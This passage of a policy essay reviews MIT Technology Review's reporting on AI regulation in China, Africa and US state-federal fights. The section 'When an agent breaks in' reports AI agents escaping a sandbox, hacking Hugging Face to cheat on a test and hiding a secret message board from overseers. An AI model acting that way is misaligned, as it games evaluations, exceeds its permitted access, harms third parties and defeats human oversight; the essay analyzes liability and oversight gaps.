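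The magazine's reporters leaned toward the first group. In the week of the summit, Heikkilä's newsletter covered Joy Buolamwini, whose face-analysis findings Hao had cited in 2019, and Amazon's attacks on her. Ryan-Mosley's column acknowledged that existential risk "got the biggest headlines", then reported warnings from advocates and researchers that it distracted from problems such as medical AI that misdiagnoses Black and brown patients more often. She called existential risk "the coming robot wars" and quoted nobody who worried about it. The harms she described were real and better documented, but someone relying on these articles would have struggled to understand why 28 governments had gone to Bletchley, or why Biden's order contained both civil rights provisions and a reporting duty for giant models. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called the summit "a substantive contribution"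 to global governance while acknowledging that its focus on long-term risk was controversial. A similar assessment would have helped the magazine's readers.

### China and Africa

China had binding rules on generative AI before either the United States or Europe. Yang covered the country in China Report, the magazine's weekly newsletter on Chinese technology. In May 2023, *China isn't waiting to set down rules on generative AI* (Yang, 2023) examined draft rules that China's internet regulator had published the month before. Yang thought some clauses matched what Western critics of AI wanted, because they required respect for privacy and intellectual property in training data, no discrimination, and openness about where the data came from. Yang saw other clauses as part of China's system of censorship, such as the demands that users register under their real names and that output reflect "the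 core values of socialism".

Yang's best observation was that the maximum fine, 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), was trivial for a company able to build a large language model. Yang inferred that Beijing did not want to frighten companies away from AI, and quoted the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who described the Chinese state as both an investor in the technology and its regulator. The final rules supported this inference. Teng (2023), reporting for Agence France-Presse that August, wrote that experts considered them "diluted" from the draft. Yang was wrong only about the pace, expecting the process to take at least several more months. The regulator finished in July, and the rules applied from 15 August.

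The newsletter also compared China's method with Europe's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought that writing a separate rule for each new technology made China's rules more precise, but meant starting again whenever something new appeared. Yang wondered whether another viral product would soon force Beijing to start again. In April 2026 Chinese agencies issued rules specifically for AI companions and other humanlike services, which a University of Cologne blog describes as the first of their kind in the world.

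MIT Technology Review gave Africa less attention. The main article, Abdullahi Tsanni's *Africa's push to regulate AI starts now* (March 2024), described a draft policy from the African Union's development agency and a disagreement over whether countries with little computing infrastructure should regulate AI yet or concentrate on building it. The Union adopted its *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) in July. Tsanni's "starts now" was optimistic if it meant enforceable law. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge examined 99 African Union documents bearing on AI and found that most were broad digital policies or communiqués with no binding force.

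## Federal power and state laws in the US, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the main federal rule on advanced AI models, which left the states as the most likely source of new rules. Over the next two years, MIT Technology Review's reporters followed a dispute over whether states could regulate AI, and then found that the state laws already passed covered less than people might expect.

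### Lobbying, the FTC and chatbots

In January 2025, James O'Donnell reported that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before, and that AI executives had begun to describe their industry's success as a matter of national security. In the first three months of 2026 alone, OpenAI spent $1 million and its rival Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent more than either.

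In July 2025 O'Donnell wrote about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had punished several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. One of them, Evolv, sold weapons scanners to schools. In its new AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its Biden-era cases and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* noted. O'Donnell thought this would weaken the federal agency most active against misleading AI products.

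Two months later the same agency ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. California's legislature had just passed a bill on the subject. O'Donnell expected pressure from both parties to produce the patchwork of state rules that OpenAI had lobbied against. States then moved in that direction, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing the California bill that October and other states taking up the subject in 2026.

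### The moratorium

By then Congress had rejected one attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with some exceptions. The Senate's version would instead have denied some federal broadband funds to states that enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

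Grace Huckins explained the vote in "Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era" (July 2025). The moratorium could have blocked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and laws in Utah and California on identifying AI-generated content. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, told Huckins that it would probably also have killed his new safety bill, SB 53. Democrats in Congress, forty state attorneys general and more than 250 state legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican senator from Tennessee, was the decisive opponent. She agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz and then backed out.

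Huckins saw the breadth of this coalition as a sign of a political shift. AI can affect almost anyone's livelihood, so a senator worried about Nashville's musicians and a legislator from San Francisco now both had reason to regulate it. But Huckins also gave two reasons to doubt this shift: Blackburn cared mainly about child safety and musicians' control of their likenesses, and the White House may have dropped the clause simply to get the bill passed by 4 July. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, added that the coalition knew what it opposed but not yet what it wanted.

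The lopsided vote is weak evidence for Huckins' thesis, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause after the compromise collapsed. Later events support the thesis better. Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described preemption as a "flashpoint" among Republicans, dividing those who want less regulation from those who defend states' rights.

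### The order of December 2025

After Congress failed a second time to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order he signed on 11 December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in federal court. According to The Next Web (2026), the task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce or that federal law preempted it. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and states with such laws risked losing some broadband money. Trump's advisers were to draft a national law for Congress to pass.

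The order exempted some subjects from that proposed law, including child safety. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* noted that the list of exemptions ended with "other topics as shall be determined" and took this as an admission that uniform rules are hard to write.

None of this cancelled any state law. The legal grounds for doing so were also weak, since there was still little federal law on AI, and in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California law on pork sales even though it mostly affected farmers in other states.

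### Michelle Kim's forecasts

Six weeks after the order, Michelle Kim's "America's coming war over AI regulation" (January 2026) made predictions about what would happen next that are specific enough to be worth checking.

Kim expected the fight to move to the courts, where the administration would struggle. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told her that the administration would probably challenge a few rules on bias and transparency in Democratic states. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's discrimination law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) identified it as the only state law that the order had named. The Justice Department objected that the law made an exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity, and said that laws like it forced AI models to "produce false results".

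No judge ruled on that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the case because legislators might replace the law. Their replacement bill dropped the bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Kim had thought Democratic states were the least likely to give way. Colorado is a counterexample, though its politicians had been trying to soften the law since before the order.

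Minnesota has kept its ban on "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of real people. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The administration has therefore struggled in court, as Kim expected, but these cases have not settled how far it can go in opposing state laws.

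Kim's best forecast was that some Republican states would retreat to avoid Trump's attention or keep their broadband money. Bills on the most powerful models stalled or were watered down in Nebraska, Florida and Utah after federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, while bills to protect children from chatbots advanced. Kim had named child safety as the most likely subject of agreement. The White House fought hard even against one Republican legislator's modest bill, which covered only the largest developers and capped penalties at $1 million.

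**Congress.** Kim wrote that Congress would not pass an AI law in 2026, and by early December it had not. The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March, and Blackburn released her own bill. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and override state ones. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that no such bill could pass without support from both parties. In Kim's article, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who raises money for candidates who favor regulation, said that the order hardened both sides' positions. The joint draft is slight evidence against his claim.

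**Campaign money.** Kim made the safe prediction that rival political groups would spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but did not say which side would win. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation and whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already raised $125 million. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is on Carson's side.

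### When an agent breaks in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a sealed-off testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Similar disclosures about other companies' models followed. On 28 September the magazine published "Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?" The article is its most useful piece on the state laws because it applies them to a real case. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarized the article, and Sina's *当AI失控，谁来担责？* (2026) carried it in Chinese.

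According to the article, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone what had happened. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report critical safety incidents. The article defines these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or in which a model deceives its developer outside an evaluation in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told the magazine that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify.

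That summary makes SB 53 look weaker than it is. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

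The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they apply to the second and fourth items but not to the first and third. If a developer lost control of a model and it injured one person, the developer would have to report it, though a reader of the article would think otherwise.

Even allowing for the mistake, California's law does not cover the Hugging Face hack, because nobody was hurt. California officials also concluded that the hack fell outside the law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's deception clause comes closest to covering it, because OpenAI's agents had set up a secret message board, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to provoke deceit. But the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law could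 not have applied, because it does not take effect until January 2027.

The article's discussion of disclosure also omits the risk assessments required by SB 53. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency office assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law forbids them to lie about such risks, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained. The hack began in an internal test, and although these assessments may not describe particular incidents, they give the state more information than the article implies.

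A lawsuit would usually be the way to find out what went wrong, because a court can make the defendant hand over documents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, saw plausible grounds for a negligence claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused it a loss. Weil thought OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored the agents more closely. According to the article, employees who noticed the secret message board could also have alerted the safety team immediately.

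Weil also wrote, in a piece quoted by eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee, rather than its agents, had broken in. The law does not treat software as an employee, so a victim has to prove carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described the main alternative, strict liability, under which a company would pay for the harm its agents cause even if it had been careful.

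Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the resources, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. The article suggests that the threat of liability alone can make laboratories more careful, and notes that OpenAI promised better safeguards afterward. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and several investigations.

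Alabama, Montana, California and a coalition of 15 other states demanded information from OpenAI under laws that include their consumer protection statutes. Those statutes are meant to catch businesses that cheat their customers, so an attorney general would have to show that OpenAI deceived consumers or harmed them unfairly. But Hugging Face's complaint is that it was hacked. Even a successful case might not establish whether OpenAI's sandbox was adequate.

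Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thought a criminal investigation might be a better tool. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally break into a computer without authorization, but according to the article, no court has found an AI agent capable of that intent. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said there was no sign that the companies had told their agents to enter anyone's network. Another former official, Michael Zweiback, thought prosecutors did have laws they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The MIT Technology Review article would have been stronger if it had included a view like his.

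**Audits.** OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the hack, but it restricted their access to the models, limited the length of their investigation and had the final say over what they published. Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason not to upset it. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires annual outside audits, starting in 2028. California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to submit to an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

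### Did lobbying weaken the law?

The article attributes these gaps to intense industry lobbying. Its main example is SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut a model down, and broader incident reporting, including some incidents in which a model acted on its own and nobody was hurt. A bill like that would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack.

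The timing supports the claim. Sherwood News reported that in August 2024, after technology companies objected, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was also weakened after industry lobbying. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. However, not every change helped the industry. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths in an earlier Assembly analysis to 50 in the final version.

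Lobbying only partly explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047. His stated reason was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. The companies also disagreed among themselves. The article mentions Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but Anthropic said after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53.

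Newsom has since moved toward SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study mandatory audits, wider incident reporting and kill switches, and in November he published recommendations that included a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state policy "by about two years".

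### The case for one national rule

Trump argues that the country needs a single federal standard rather than "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the case in more detail. Its analyst Adam Thierer proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024, a year before the House voted for one. AI services cross state lines as soon as they go online, so a developer may have to obey every state's rules. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret those rules, but a startup may not be able to. And if companies build their products to satisfy the strictest big state, Californian legislators end up making policy for people in other states, who cannot vote them out.

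The last point is hard to dismiss. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that supports careful implementation of SB 53, also holds that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The burden on small companies is a weaker objection to the laws on advanced models, because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection is stronger against a law like Colorado's original one, which covered businesses that merely used AI to screen job applicants or decide on loans.

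MIT Technology Review only outlined this case. Huckins and Kim each mentioned the patchwork and the fear that it would slow innovation, but neither explained who would bear the costs or examined whether state laws conflict. The September article devoted even less space to the case. The legal experts it quoted on disclosure, lawsuits, investigations and audits all thought the existing tools were inadequate, and it presented the industry's opposition mainly as lobbying.

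Preemption also matters for the article's remedy, because negligence claims like the one Weil described normally rest on state law. The White House's March framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). By September the administration was no longer united on this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for.
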